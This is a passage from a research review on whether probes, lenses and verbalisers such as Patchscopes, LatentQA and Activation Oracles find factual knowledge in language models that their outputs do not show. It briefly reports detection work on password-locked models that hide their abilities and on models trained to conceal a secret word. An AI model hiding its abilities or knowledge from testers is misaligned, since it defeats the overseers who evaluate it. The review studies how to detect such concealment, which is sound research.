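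*Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues, 2026) uses a baseline that makes such an explanation much less likely. The researchers tested whether a model's hidden states contain anything about its own success that another model's hidden states don't. For each of Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, they trained probes to predict from the question whether that model would answer correctly. The probes used the model's own hidden states, those of the other two models, or those of a large embedding model.

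On the full test sets, a model's own hidden states had no consistent advantage over other models' hidden states in predicting whether it would answer correctly. Gemma's were often the best for predicting the success of the other models. One possible reason is that any two of the models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of the factual questions, so a probe that predicts whether Gemma will answer correctly will usually be right about Llama too.

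Ashuach and colleagues therefore scored the same trained probes only on questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. Probes on the target's own hidden states then did better than probes on the other model's in all nine combinations of three models and three factual datasets. They had no such advantage in mathematics. On factual questions, the advantage was absent in the early layers and grew from roughly a third of the way through the network, which fits the idea that it comes from retrieving stored facts.

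The baseline was much stronger than Kazei's prompt features, since it could recognise famous names and answer many of the questions. The gain remained because the researchers looked only at questions where the outside model's ability to answer was a poor predictor of the target model's. The same approach could help with other factual probes whose results disappear when averaged over easy questions.

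However, the advantage was small. In a version of the experiment that added the larger Qwen3-32B, the advantage on TriviaQA was between 0.015 and 0.034 AUC for the three original targets. Judging from the reported figures, those targets' own probes scored only about 0.50 to 0.57 on these questions, barely better than guessing.

The selection of questions also puts the outside model at a disadvantage. The target fails on every selected question that the outside model gets right, so any sign of success in the outside model's hidden states leads the probe to the wrong prediction. This may explain part of the gap. The mathematics results are somewhat reassuring, because the same selection produced no gap there.

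Ashuach and colleagues also used only the hidden states of other models as baselines. They did not compare their probes with the probability the target model gives to its own answer, which a tester who can run the model can measure by asking it the question.

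## Comparing hidden states with the model's output probabilities

*Inside-Out* (Gekhman and colleagues) tested whether a linear probe on a model's hidden states ranks answers better than the model's own output probabilities do, a comparison that Ashuach and colleagues left out. The probe did better by a relative 40% on average, and Gekhman and colleagues concluded that language models store more facts than their outputs express. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (Villuri, Shaik and Doboli, 2026) later argued that most of what such studies call hidden knowledge is already present in the output probabilities. Its evidence comes from logic problems, and only part of it applies to stored facts.

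### Ranking every answer to a question

Gekhman and colleagues rate each method with a number called K, which they calculate separately for every question. Let $A$ be the set of correct answers, including different names for the same thing, and $B$ the set of plausible wrong ones. If a method gives answer $a$ to question $q$ the score $S(q,a)$, then

$$K=\frac{1}{|A|\,|B|}\sum_{a\in A}\sum_{b\in B}\mathbb 1\big[S(q,a)>S(q,b)\big].$$

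K is the share of correct–incorrect answer pairs in which the method scores the correct answer higher. A stricter score, K*, is 1 if the method ranks every pair correctly and 0 otherwise. The full definition also averages K over different wordings of the question, but the experiments used a single wording to save computing time.

In one example, Gemma-2-9B is asked which company produces the Volvo B58. The Volvo B58 is a bus made by Volvo Buses, but B58 is also the name of a BMW engine. The table shows how the three output baselines and the probe scored six candidate answers.

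| Answer | Correct? | Sequence probability | Normalised probability | P(True) | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | yes | ≈ 0 | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | yes | 0.012 | 0.110 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW | no | 0.761 | 0.873 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| BMW Group | no | 0.001 | 0.114 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | no | ≈ 0 | 0.036 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| Stellantis | no | ≈ 0 | 0.041 | ≈ 0 | 0.002 |
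| **K** | | 3/8 | 2/8 | 5/8 | 8/8 |

Two correct and four wrong answers make eight pairs of one correct and one wrong answer. By sequence probability, "Volvo" scores higher than every wrong answer except BMW, and "Volvo Buses" scores higher than none, so K is 3/8. P(True) gives "Volvo Buses" and "BMW Group" the same score, which K counts as a loss. AUC usually counts a tie as half a win, which would raise P(True)'s result from 5/8 to 5.5/8.

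The probe ranks all eight pairs correctly, even though it gives both correct answers a probability below 0.5. A classifier with a cut-off at 0.5 would have rejected all six answers. K measures only the order of the answers to one question, so a probe can't raise it by recognising easy questions. A probe that gave every answer to a question the same score would have a K of 0.

A model has hidden knowledge of a set of facts, by their definition, if some method with access to its internals has a higher average K than every method limited to its output probabilities. The difference must also be large enough to rule out chance. Nobody can test every output method, so the result depends on which ones the researchers try.

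### Three models and four relations

The questions come from EntityQuestions and ask whom a person is married to, which company makes a product, who wrote a work and which record label represents an artist. Gekhman and colleagues chose these relations because the answers are hard to guess and each question has a single clear answer. They tested the chat versions of Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B on about 1,700 questions each.

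For every question, they collected the model's greedy answer and 1,000 sampled ones, and a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model judged which were correct. They added the gold answer for the 64% of questions where it was missing. They dropped about 8% of questions because every sampled answer was correct, which left no incorrect answers to rank against the correct ones.

Sampling from the model makes the test harder because it provides wrong answers to which the model assigns relatively high probability. If the only candidates had been "Volvo" and "BMW engines", all four methods would have ranked the Volvo example correctly.

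The probe was a logistic regression on the hidden state after the model had processed a question and a candidate answer. The researchers trained it on 2,000 questions that the model answered correctly with greedy decoding. For each question, they paired the correct answer with a wrong one sampled at a high temperature, which makes unlikely tokens more common. They left out questions the model got wrong because the probe might otherwise learn to detect whether the model knows the answer, instead of which answer is right.

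The probe had the highest average K for all 12 combinations of model and relation, and every lead over the best output baseline was statistically significant. The relative lead was 57% for Gemma, only 14% for Llama and, by inference, about 49% for Mistral. These percentages can sound larger than the absolute differences in K. For example, an increase from 0.50 to 0.70 is a relative gain of 40%.

P(True) was the best output baseline in every case, so the models were better at judging a proposed answer than at giving the correct answer a high probability. Other evidence for this gap is mixed. *The Future of Facts* (2026) cites a study that found no gap for Qwen-2 on Natural Questions. In its own experiments with invented facts, the gap was robust only within a certain range of exposure to the facts in training.

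### Correct answers that never came up

For 56% of the questions, all 1,000 sampled answers were wrong. In some of these cases, making up 9% of all questions, the probe still scored the gold answer above every wrong candidate. The share fell to 7.2% when Gekhman and colleagues also required the model to give the gold answer a probability below 1%.

Luck is an unlikely explanation. The judge labelled about 315,000 different answers to the marriage questions, an average of more than 200 per question, and a random ranking of that many answers would rarely put the gold answer first.

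A more serious possibility is that the probe recognised how correct answers are written. The training procedure kept a greedy answer only if it matched the gold answer exactly, so every correct training example was spelled as in the database. The wrong examples were sampled at high temperature, which makes malformed answers more likely. A probe could therefore learn to prefer database-style names, such as the gold answers added at test time.

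The wording of the question can also reveal the answer. In the Volvo example, both correct answers share a word with the question and none of the wrong ones do, so a rule that ranks such answers higher would also get 8/8. Gekhman and colleagues removed questions that contained the gold answer, but the question about the "Volvo B58" passed this filter because it doesn't contain the full gold answer, "Volvo Buses". Married couples often share a surname, so the same rule could also help with questions about spouses. It should help much less with questions about authors and record labels, where the probe also did better.

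Comparing the probe only with output probabilities can't rule out these shortcuts, though they may explain little of the result. A classifier trained on the same 2,000 questions, but given only the question and the candidate answer, would show how much they matter.

### Choosing one answer out of a thousand

If a probe ranks answers well, a developer could sample many answers and keep the one with the highest probe score. Gekhman and colleagues tested this with the 1,000 samples per question. The table shows the percentage of questions answered correctly.

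| Method | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B | Gemma-2-9B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 22.1 | 18.8 | 22.7 | 21.2 |
| Most common sampled answer | 23.7 | 19.7 | 22.6 | 22.0 |
| Highest sequence probability | 23.6 | 20.0 | 23.2 | 22.3 |
| Highest probe score | 25.4 | 22.0 | 23.7 | 23.7 |
| Highest probe score, gold answer added | 34.5 | 33.9 | 27.6 | 32.0 |
| Any correct answer in the sample | 44.2 | 38.9 | 49.8 | 44.3 |

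The probe beat greedy decoding by 2.5 points, a relative gain of 12%. It beat sequence probability, which needs no training, by 1.4 points. The comparison omits P(True), the strongest output baseline for K, so the table doesn't show that choosing well requires hidden states.

Adding the gold answer to the list raised the probe's accuracy to 32.0%. Gekhman and colleagues take this as evidence that much of the potential gain can't be realized because the model doesn't generate the answers it would rank first. But even when the sample contained a correct answer, the probe picked one only about half the time.

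A large lead in K did not mean a large gain in accuracy. Gemma had the biggest lead in K, 57%, but the smallest gain over greedy decoding, one percentage point. K counts every pair equally, including pairs of low-ranked answers, whereas accuracy depends only on the top-ranked answer.

### A model that always says yes

Villuri and colleagues asked models whether a conclusion followed from a list of premises. Half of their 1,200 conclusions were valid, and each of the others differed from a valid one by a single edit, such as a negation or two swapped nouns. Qwen3-0.6B answered YES every time, so its accuracy was 50%.

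The model's output probabilities still separated the valid conclusions from the invalid ones. The researchers subtracted the logit for NO from the logit for YES to get the margin

$$m=z_{\text{YES}}-z_{\text{NO}}.$$

If the model must choose between the two words, it outputs YES whenever $m$ is above zero. Suppose $m$ is about 4 for valid conclusions and about 2 for invalid ones. The model then always outputs YES, although a threshold of 3 would separate the two groups. Similarly, Qwen3-0.6B's margins were all positive but had an AUC of 0.887.

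The researchers fitted one threshold on 29 of the 30 logical structures in the data and tested it on the remaining one, repeating this for each structure. The table compares the result with a linear probe, which they also tested on structures left out of its training data.

| Measure | Qwen3-0.6B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the written reply | 50.0% | 93.2% | 84.8% |
| Accuracy with a fitted threshold | 81.0% | 92.7% | 94.2% |
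| AUC of the margin | 0.887 | 0.979 | 0.980 |
| AUC of the probe | 0.964 | 0.989 | 0.989 |

Adjusting a single threshold on the margin raised the smallest model's accuracy by 31 points. Setting the threshold at the median margin worked equally well and required knowing only that half of the conclusions are valid. The 8B model scored below the 4B model because 113 of its replies contained neither YES nor NO. Reading the margin instead of the reply avoided this problem.

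Four worked examples in the prompt had much the same effect as the threshold. They shifted the smallest model's margins so that about half were positive, and accuracy rose to about 81%. The AUC barely changed, from 0.880 to 0.893, so the examples had mostly corrected the model's tendency to answer YES. Written reasoning raised accuracy to 90.2%, which no threshold on the original margins could reach.

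The probe had a small advantage at every model size, but the advantage shrank from 0.076 at 0.6B to 0.008 at 8B. Part of the probe's success came from recognising implausible conclusions. A probe on the smallest model's hidden states reached an AUC of 0.817 even when the input left out the premises. On conclusions with swapped roles, which use the same words as the valid ones, that probe reached only 0.592, compared with 0.915 for a probe when the input included the premises.

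In a second task, the models had to check the final position of an ant after a few moves on a grid. For the smallest model on short paths, the margin had an AUC of 0.587 and the probe had an AUC of 0.704. The probe's lead was larger than in the logic task, so even in this study the margin did not always contain most of the information the probe found.

### What the text of an answer reveals

Villuri and colleagues also had models write their own conclusions, which is closer to how most probing studies work, and had two leading commercial models judge the results. They then compared probes with a classifier that used ten features of the written answer, including its length, format and completeness.

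For the 4B model, the ten features had an AUC of 0.947 on logical structures not seen in training, compared with 0.818 for the probe. With more lenient grading, the figures were 0.970 and 0.837. The features did well because the model often made visible errors, such as fragments and unfinished conclusions. Combining hidden states with the features did no better than using the features alone.

Crude grading also made the probe look better than it was. When the researchers graded answers by matching keywords, 15.7% counted as correct, compared with 5.5% under the stricter judges. The probe's AUC with keyword grading was 0.856, but keyword labels depend partly on the form of the answer, so the probe could predict them without detecting whether the logic was right.

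This baseline is simple enough to include in any study that probes a model's own answers. For short factual answers, useful features would include the number of words, capital letters, extra explanations and words shared with the question. These features probably matter less for names than for whole sentences, but they would directly test the shortcuts in *Inside-Out*.

### Does this explain the factual results?

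A badly placed threshold can't explain the gap in *Inside-Out*. Adding the same number to every score leaves K unchanged, because

$$S(q,a)+c>S(q,b)+c$$

holds exactly when $S(q,a)>S(q,b)$. In the Volvo example, any threshold on P(True) that accepts "Volvo" also accepts "BMW" and "BMW Group". The model's probabilities put the answers in the wrong order, and moving the threshold doesn't reorder them.

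Gekhman and colleagues had also tested a kind of margin. Their P(True) uses only the logits of two letters, A for a correct answer and B for an incorrect one. It increases with the margin $z_A-z_B$ and therefore ranks the answers in the same order. The probe outperformed P(True) for all three models, so a margin does not generally recover everything a factual probe finds.

The difference in tasks may explain why the margin did better in logic. A logic problem contains everything needed to solve it, while a factual question requires the model to retrieve information from its weights. The measures also differ, since Villuri and colleagues' AUC compares conclusions from different problems, while K compares answers to the same question.

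Their results still suggest that *Inside-Out* used weak output baselines. Asking a model to give its verdict as an arbitrary letter can work poorly. When Villuri and colleagues had Qwen3-4B answer with A or B instead of words, the margin had an AUC of 0.03 for one order of the options, so the model almost always ranked valid conclusions below invalid ones. P(True), the best output baseline in *Inside-Out*, did not fail that badly, but asking for "yes" or "no" might have improved it, and so might letting the model reason before judging an answer.

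The comparison was also uneven because only the probe was trained on labelled data, a set of 2,000 questions. A fairer output baseline would be a classifier trained on the same questions, with the three output scores, the probability of each answer token, and simple text features as inputs. It might rank the answers considerably better than any of the three scores alone.

Stronger baselines have reduced the advantage of hidden states elsewhere. On Kirin's logic puzzles, hidden states raised AUC by 0.153 over a baseline of log probabilities, but by only about 0.05 when the baseline also included features of the question.

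But hidden states can improve detection when combined with other features, even if they do no better by themselves. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) tried to separate facts that a model knows but conceals from facts it doesn't know. For a model that hides its abilities unless the prompt contains a password, a detector using hidden states had an AUC of 0.892, compared with 0.845 for features available without internal access. Combining them raised the AUC to 0.929. For a model changed by "circuit breaking", a safety method that disrupts its internal processing of unwanted content, the hidden states did slightly worse than the other features (0.848 against 0.860), but the combination reached 0.899. Testing the probe and the output scores together on the *Inside-Out* questions would be more informative than comparing K for the probe with K for each output score.

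### Reading the layers in between

Testers can also turn a hidden state into word probabilities before the model has finished processing the text. The simplest method is the logit lens, which dates from 2020. It takes the hidden state $h_\ell$ from layer $\ell$ and treats it as if it came from the last layer:

$$z_\ell=W\,\text{norm}(h_\ell).$$

Here $W$ is the matrix the model uses to compute its logits, and "norm" is the rescaling step it applies just before multiplying by $W$. For the prompt "The capital of Uganda is", a tester can track the rank of "Kampala" at each layer. If it ranks first at layer 20 but not in the final output, later layers may have suppressed it.

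The logit lens works reasonably well on GPT-2 but fails on several other models. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) found in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* that for BLOOM and a small OPT model, the lens's top prediction in more than half of the layers was often the input token. The lens also favours some words over others. One cause is that different layers represent information differently, so a matrix made for the last layer can misread earlier ones.

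Their tuned lens adds a correction for each layer:

$$z_\ell=W\,\text{norm}(A_\ell h_\ell+b_\ell).$$

The tuned lens uses a matrix $A_\ell$ and a vector $b_\ell$, trained to bring the layer's probabilities as close as possible to the model's final ones. On models with up to 20 billion parameters, it predicted the next token better than the logit lens and was much less biased toward particular words.

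A tuned lens is trained on ordinary text without labelled facts, which makes it a useful addition to a classifier probe. If the lens at some layer ranks answers better than the final output does, the improvement can't come from learning to guess from similar labelled facts. The tester should choose the layer using separate questions, as with any probe.

A lens can also miss facts that a probe would find, because it is trained to match the model's final output rather than the correct answer. If the final output favors BMW, training pushes the lens toward BMW at every layer. Both lenses also predict one token at a time, so testing an answer of several words requires either reading the lens at each token or comparing only first tokens.

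Predictions from early layers need particular care. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) applied the tuned lens and found that very common tokens dominate there. An early layer may therefore predict "Paris" only because it is a common word, which could be tested by replacing the subject with a meaningless string. The tuned lens also does not always outperform the logit lens. *LatentLens* (2026) compared the two on tokens that represent parts of an image, and found that the tuned lens's share of interpretable readings was 1.8 percentage points higher for one pair of language and image models but lower for three other pairs.

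Lens readings can also be fed to a classifier. *LLM Microscope* (2025) uses them to predict whether an answer is correct, with features such as how spread out each layer's probabilities are and how highly each layer ranks the model's final output token. Such a classifier uses hidden states, so it belongs with the probes in a comparison, not with the output baselines.

### How much a few dozen logits contain

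Most output baselines reduce the model's probabilities to a single number, which discards a lot of information. To measure how much, Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026), in *What do your logits know?*, showed models an image and asked whether it contained a certain object. They then trained classifiers to predict other properties of the image from the hidden states, tuned-lens readings, or the final logits for the first word of the reply.

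The table shows results for Qwen3-VL-8B on computer-generated pictures of simple shapes. The last column gives the average error in the predicted number of other objects.

| Input to the classifier | Colour of the object | Shape of the object | Error in number of other objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12% | 33% | 2.00 |
| Top two final logits, in practice "yes" and "no" | 14% | 37% | 1.78 |
| One final logit per layer of the model, 30 to 40 in all | 84% | 87% | 1.51 |
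| Twice as many final logits | 85% | 98% | 1.27 |
| Tuned-lens logits for "yes" and "no" at every layer | 62% | 93% | 1.13 |
| Best hidden state | 85% | 100% | 0.60 |

The logits for "yes" and "no" contained almost no information about the object's colour. A few dozen final logits contained nearly as much as the best hidden state, even though the model only had to answer yes or no. Hidden states were still clearly more informative about the other objects in the picture. Some questions mentioned the object's colour, which made it easier to predict, but the classifiers could also predict properties that the question didn't mention.

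The row with twice as many final logits contains as many numbers as the tuned-lens row. The final logits did better on the object in question and slightly worse on the number of other objects. Many companies show outside users the 20 most probable tokens, and with only those, accuracy on the object's colour was between 37% and 48%. A tester who can see a commercial model's top tokens can therefore build a better output baseline than the margin, but not as good as one built from the full logits.

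The study measured what a model extracts from an image rather than what it has stored, so it doesn't show how much using more logits would improve a factual baseline. To test this, a tester could ask the model whether "Volvo Buses" is correct, record the 100 or so highest logits, and train a linear classifier on them with the same examples as the probe. If the classifier's K comes close to the probe's, the knowledge was already in the output logits, outside the two that P(True) uses.

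The definition of hidden knowledge has a problem if output methods can use all of the model's output probabilities. Apart from a constant, every log probability is a weighted sum of the numbers in the last hidden state. A typical vocabulary gives tens of thousands of these equations, while the hidden state has about 4,000 unknown numbers, so a tester with all the probabilities can usually solve for the hidden state. A probe on the last layer would then count as an output method. To show hidden knowledge in the strictest sense, a probe on an earlier layer would have to beat one on the last layer.

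### Larger models and better prompts

*Inside-Out* tested models only up to 9 billion parameters because of the cost. Two later studies include larger models and suggest a simpler explanation for some of the gap: many stored facts are hard to retrieve with a plain question.

Calderon and colleagues suggest that knowledge that seems accessible only through a model's internals may appear in its output given the right prompt. In their tests, Gemini-3-Pro had encoded 99.5% of facts from the most popular Wikipedia pages and 94.5% of those from the least popular. Without reasoning, it could recall 84.6% of the encoded popular facts but only 63.3% of the encoded obscure ones. Text resembling the original page was enough for the model to produce most of the obscure facts, though it may also have made some of them easier to guess.

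As Gemma 3 grew from 1 to 27 billion parameters, the share of facts it had failed to encode fell from 85% to 23%, while the share it had encoded but could not recall without reasoning rose to as much as 40%. If probes find facts that models have encoded but fail to recall, they might find more of them in larger models.

In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman and colleagues used the same four relations as in *Inside-Out*. Reasoning helped Qwen3-32B proportionally more than it helped the two more capable Gemini models, and they interpret this as a sign that weaker models have more hidden knowledge. Reasoning also brings out answers that repeated sampling misses, so some answers that never came up in *Inside-Out* might appear in the output if the model could reason first.

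Even without a better prompt, the correct answer often ranks high among the model's candidates. *Are LLMs Really Not Knowledgeable?* examined individual token probabilities and found this even when the model gave a wrong answer or said it was unsure. It proposes counting a fact as retained if the answer is among the k most probable candidates. This method doesn't require hidden states, but a larger k makes it more likely that the correct answer is included by chance.

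None of these three explanations rules out hidden knowledge as *Inside-Out* defines it. Calderon and colleagues and *Thinking to Recall* did not train probes, so their results don't show whether a probe would still score a higher K than a large model that could reason before judging each answer.

A lead in K also does not show by itself that the model learned the fact in training. Ye and colleagues criticise both output tests and probes for rarely checking what a model saw during training. With a model whose training text is public, such as OLMo 2, a tester could check this directly by calculating K separately for facts that appear in the text and for similar facts that do not. If the probe has the same lead on both, it is probably detecting something other than stored facts.

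## Judging methods that describe hidden states in words

A classifier probe can only choose among answers that the tester supplies. A verbaliser is a language model that receives another model's hidden states and describes them in words, so a tester can ask it an open question such as "Which company made this?" Like any pretrained language model used as a decoder, a verbaliser may draw its answer from its own weights instead of the hidden states. If it receives hidden states from a text about the Volvo B58 and writes "Volvo Buses", it may have recovered only the name "Volvo B58" from them and supplied the manufacturer from its own weights.

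Information about the target model is privileged if a tester can get it from the model's internals but not by prompting the model or reading its input. A verbaliser provides more than the prompting and text-only baselines only if it conveys privileged information.

### What goes in, what researchers train, what comes out

Patchscopes, by Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2024), needs no training if the target model and the verbaliser are copies of the same model. The tester runs the target on a text and saves the hidden state of one token. The tester then gives the verbaliser a prompt with a placeholder, such as "The company which developed x", and replaces the hidden state at "x" with the saved one. The verbaliser continues the sentence. If the two models are different, the tester first fits a matrix and a vector that translate between their hidden states. SelfIE, by Chen and colleagues (2024),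 works similarly. The logit lens is a special case of Patchscopes.

Pan, Chen and Steinhardt (2024), in *LatentQA*, trained the verbaliser instead. They paired hidden states with questions and answers, mostly about hidden instructions given to the target, such as talking like a pirate. The verbaliser learns to answer each question from the hidden states of all tokens at one layer. They report that it beat other probing methods at finding hidden instructions and extracting facts.

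Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained verbalisers on more varied data. An Activation Oracle's prompt contains one placeholder for each hidden state, followed by a question. After the oracle's second layer, the method adds the target's hidden state $v$ to the oracle's own hidden state $h$ at the placeholder:

$$h'=h+\lVert h\rVert\,\frac{v}{\lVert v\rVert}.$$

The formula rescales $v$ to the length of $h$ before adding it, so only the direction of $v$ matters. In about 600,000 of the million training examples, the oracle must predict the words before or after the tokens it receives. Another 336,000 are yes-or-no questions, some about whether a factual statement is true, and 64,000 come from the LatentQA data. Training changes only a small add-on to the model's weights and takes about ten hours on one GPU for Qwen3-8B.

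Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, did without questions altogether. Their verbaliser writes a description $z$ of one hidden state $h$, and a second model, the reconstructor $R$, turns the description back into a vector. Training reduces the average of

$$\lVert h-R(z)\rVert^2,$$

using reinforcement learning to reward descriptions that let the reconstructor recover $h$ more accurately. Both models start as copies of the target. They first practise on text summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5, because without this practice the descriptions were nonsense.

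| Method | Hidden states inserted | What researchers train | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patchscopes, SelfIE | One token's, in place of a placeholder | Nothing, if both models are copies | A continuation of the prompt |
| LatentQA | Those of all tokens at one layer | The verbaliser | An answer to a question |
| Activation Oracle | One or more, added at placeholders | The verbaliser, on more varied data | An answer to a question |
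| Natural language autoencoder | One token's, in place of a placeholder | The verbaliser and a reconstructor | A description, with no question |

### When the input text is enough

*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2026) tests Patchscopes and LatentQA on six tasks that earlier papers had used to show that verbalisers work. The facts come from Hernandez and colleagues' dataset for linear relation decoding. The target model's input is a snippet such as "The iPhone 4s can also run iOS", and the verbaliser has to name the company. An answer counts as correct if the right name appears in the first 20 tokens.

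Their control gives the verbaliser the snippet and the same question, but no hidden states. They also trained a separate model to reconstruct the snippet from the layer 15 hidden states, then asked a plain model the question about the reconstructed text. The table shows accuracy with Llama-3.1-8B as both target and verbaliser.

| Method | Currency | Dish's country | Player's position | Player's sport | Product's maker | Star's constellation | Average |
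|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt with the text | 0.82 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.76 | 0.67 | 0.43 | 0.64 |
| LatentQA | 0.79 | 0.45 | 0.66 | 0.84 | 0.67 | 0.41 | 0.64 |
| Text reconstructed from all tokens | 0.82 | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.76 | 0.68 | 0.42 | 0.64 |
| Patchscopes | 0.31 | 0.21 | 0.41 | 0.73 | 0.32 | 0.28 | 0.38 |
| Text reconstructed from one token | 0.44 | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.49 | 0.39 | 0.05 | 0.31 |

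On average, the trained verbaliser did no better than a plain prompt. On the similar-sized Ministral, the prompt beat both verbalisers, scoring 0.68 against 0.61 for LatentQA and 0.27 for Patchscopes. Because the target and the verbaliser are copies of the same model, the plain prompt also shows what prompting the target would reveal. On average, therefore, the verbalisers revealed nothing that a tester could not have learned by asking the target.

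Small differences in the Patchscopes row mean little, because the average rose from 0.38 to 0.49 when Li and colleagues reran the same code with the inputs in sequence instead of spread over several GPUs. Their scoring was also generous. They inserted each hidden state into each of the verbaliser's 32 layers in turn and counted the question as solved if any of the 32 outputs contained the answer. With one source layer and one target layer, Patchscopes averaged about 0.10, well below the reconstructed text.

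The plain prompt shows that these tasks can be solved without hidden states. The reconstruction control tests whether the hidden states give a verbaliser enough of the text to answer without using knowledge stored in the target model. Reconstruction from the hidden states of all tokens was nearly word for word. Reconstruction from a single token's hidden state kept the structure but lost the details, so "after moving into Pizza Hut Park in 2005" became "after moving to the Emirates Stadium in 2005".

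Neither control shows where LatentQA's correct answers came from. The verbaliser and the target model store the same facts, so the verbaliser could score 0.64 either by reading the target's stored facts or by reading only the subject's name and recalling the facts itself. Separating these explanations requires facts that only one of the models has.

### Invented people

Li and colleagues created such facts with PersonaQA, a dataset about 72 invented people. Each person has a country of origin and a favourite food, drink, sport, music genre and board game. They trained the target on 500 biographies and interviews per person and left the verbaliser unchanged. They then gave the target only the text "My name is Mohammad Aziz" and asked the verbaliser for his country or favourite sport.

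The dataset has three versions. In the original, the attributes fit the name, so Mohammad Aziz comes from Pakistan and likes cricket. PersonaQA-Shuffled redistributes the attributes at random, so he comes from France and likes skiing. PersonaQA-Fantasy uses invented names and answers. For example, Gravos Brixuna of Veloria plays Zephyrball. The table gives Llama's averages over the six attributes.

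| Dataset | Plain prompt with the name | Patchscopes | LatentQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| PersonaQA | 15% | 23% | 33% |
| PersonaQA-Shuffled | 1% | 12% | 4% |
| PersonaQA-Fantasy | 0% | 0% | 0% |

LatentQA scored twice as high as the plain prompt on the original version, but the shuffled version suggests that this advantage did not come from privileged information. When the target had learned shuffled countries, LatentQA named the country the target had learned only 3% of the time and the country that fitted the name 94% of the time, so it had recovered the name and guessed the country from it. The plain prompt probably did worse on the original data because chat models often gave long replies or refused, and the grading ignored everything after 20 tokens.

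Patchscopes' 12% on the shuffled data comes mostly from sports and board games, where it reached 24% and 27%. To see how much of this was luck, Li and colleagues gave a model 32 attempts at each question without giving it any hidden states. It answered 19% correctly for both attributes, so most of Patchscopes' success probably came from having many attempts at questions with few plausible answers.

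The zeros on the fantasy version show that neither verbaliser reliably reads what the target has stored. When prompted to complete sentences about the same people, the target got between 50% and 92% right, depending on the attribute, so prompting it recovered many facts that both verbalisers missed.

But the zeros may exaggerate the failure. The word "Zephyrball" was not in the verbaliser's training data, so the verbaliser would have had to spell it from a vector. Ranking the invented answers might have detected a signal that free-text generation could not. The target model may also not retrieve anyone's favourite sport while processing "My name is", in which case those hidden states would not contain the answer.

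### Teaching the verbaliser the same facts

In a further experiment, Li and colleagues used 200 fantasy people with at most ten possible answers per attribute. They taught the target about all 200 and the verbaliser about a subset, then tested the verbaliser on 40 people held out of its training. They also ran the trained verbaliser on hidden states from an ordinary Llama that had learned nothing about this world.

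| Target model | Patchscopes | LatentQA | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had learned the facts | 35% | 24% | 25% |
| Had never learned them | 37% | 27% | – |

The verbalisers were just as accurate with the ordinary Llama, which lacked the facts, as with the taught target. Their correct answers about the ordinary Llama must have come from their own memory or from guessing, and these could also explain all their correct answers about the taught target. This is the paper's strongest evidence against treating a verbaliser's answer as a report on the target.

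Guessing may matter more here than memory. When asked directly, the taught verbaliser recalled 66% to 97% of its training facts for every attribute except country, far more than the 27% it reported for the ordinary Llama. With ten possible answers, a random guess is right 10% of the time, and favouring common answers could raise that rate. Patchscopes also still had many attempts.

The linear probe, meant to test whether the target's hidden states contained the facts, gave little evidence either way. It was trained on one hidden state of 4,096 numbers from each of 160 people, or about 16 examples per answer. With 40 test people, a score of 25% on one attribute has a standard error of about 7 percentage points. The probe might have scored 25% by using facts in the hidden states or just by predicting the most common answers, and it might have failed to score higher because the information was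 missing or because it had too little training data. Training the same probe on the ordinary Llama's hidden states would have helped to distinguish between these explanations.

### What Activation Oracles recover

Karvonen and colleagues knew of this criticism from an earlier version of the paper and built their own PersonaQA-Shuffled, with 100 people and 500 texts about each. They trained the oracle only on hidden states from the original model and applied it to the copy that had learned about the people. The target's input was again only "My name is" and a name, and the oracle answered open questions such as "What is this person's favorite food?"

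For the three open models, accuracy rose from about 5% with an untrained verbaliser to about 14% with the full oracle. The other baseline was an oracle trained only on the LatentQA data. An oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 reached 35%, but the additional kinds of training data made no clear difference for that model. The researchers did not train a linear probe because many answers applied to only three to five people.

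The design addresses much of the criticism. The oracle had never learned about these people, and the shuffling removed the link between names and attributes, so reconstructing the input would give it only a name, which carries no information about the answer.

However, the 5% baseline doesn't measure guessing. Shuffling keeps the overall frequency of each answer, and a trained oracle that replies "football" to every question about sport will beat an untrained model's rambling answers. Testers can check this without running the model again, by scoring each answer against the attributes of a different, randomly chosen person. If the 14% falls to about 5%, the difference comes from the hidden states. Running the oracle on the original model, which has no information about these people, would test the same thing more directly.

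Stronger evidence that oracles convey privileged information comes from models trained to hide a word. Cywiński and colleagues fine-tuned 20 copies of Gemma-2-9B, each to give hints about a different word, such as "moon", without writing it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time from hidden states on prompts that did not contain it, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that used internals. Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026) point out in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* that without the hidden states, the oracle's input would be the same for all 20 words, so no method could be right more than 5% of the time. All four of their oracles exceeded this limit, with accuracies between 17% and 65% depending on the method.

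This shows that a verbaliser can report something that is in the target's weights but not in the text. Probing for facts is harder, because a secret-keeping model has learned one word that affects a large share of its replies, while a factual probe has to find one fact among thousands, and only when the right subject comes up.

A plain prompt also measured stored facts much better than the oracle did. When asked directly, the PersonaQA targets answered more than 80% of open questions correctly, but only about 55% of yes-or-no questions. On the yes-or-no questions, the oracles did better than the Llama and Qwen targets themselves. This may be because the targets favour one of the two words, as Qwen3-0.6B did on the logic problems, rather than because they have hidden knowledge. Comparing AUCs instead of accuracies would settle this.

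Karvonen and colleagues also tested whether an oracle could detect a model's factual errors. Qwen3-8B had given 14 details about the film *Her*, three of them wrong. The oracle flagged three details as doubtful, and two of these were wrong. Asking Qwen follow-up questions about its claims worked about as well, so the researchers didn't pursue this use of the oracle.

### Better training and the text baseline

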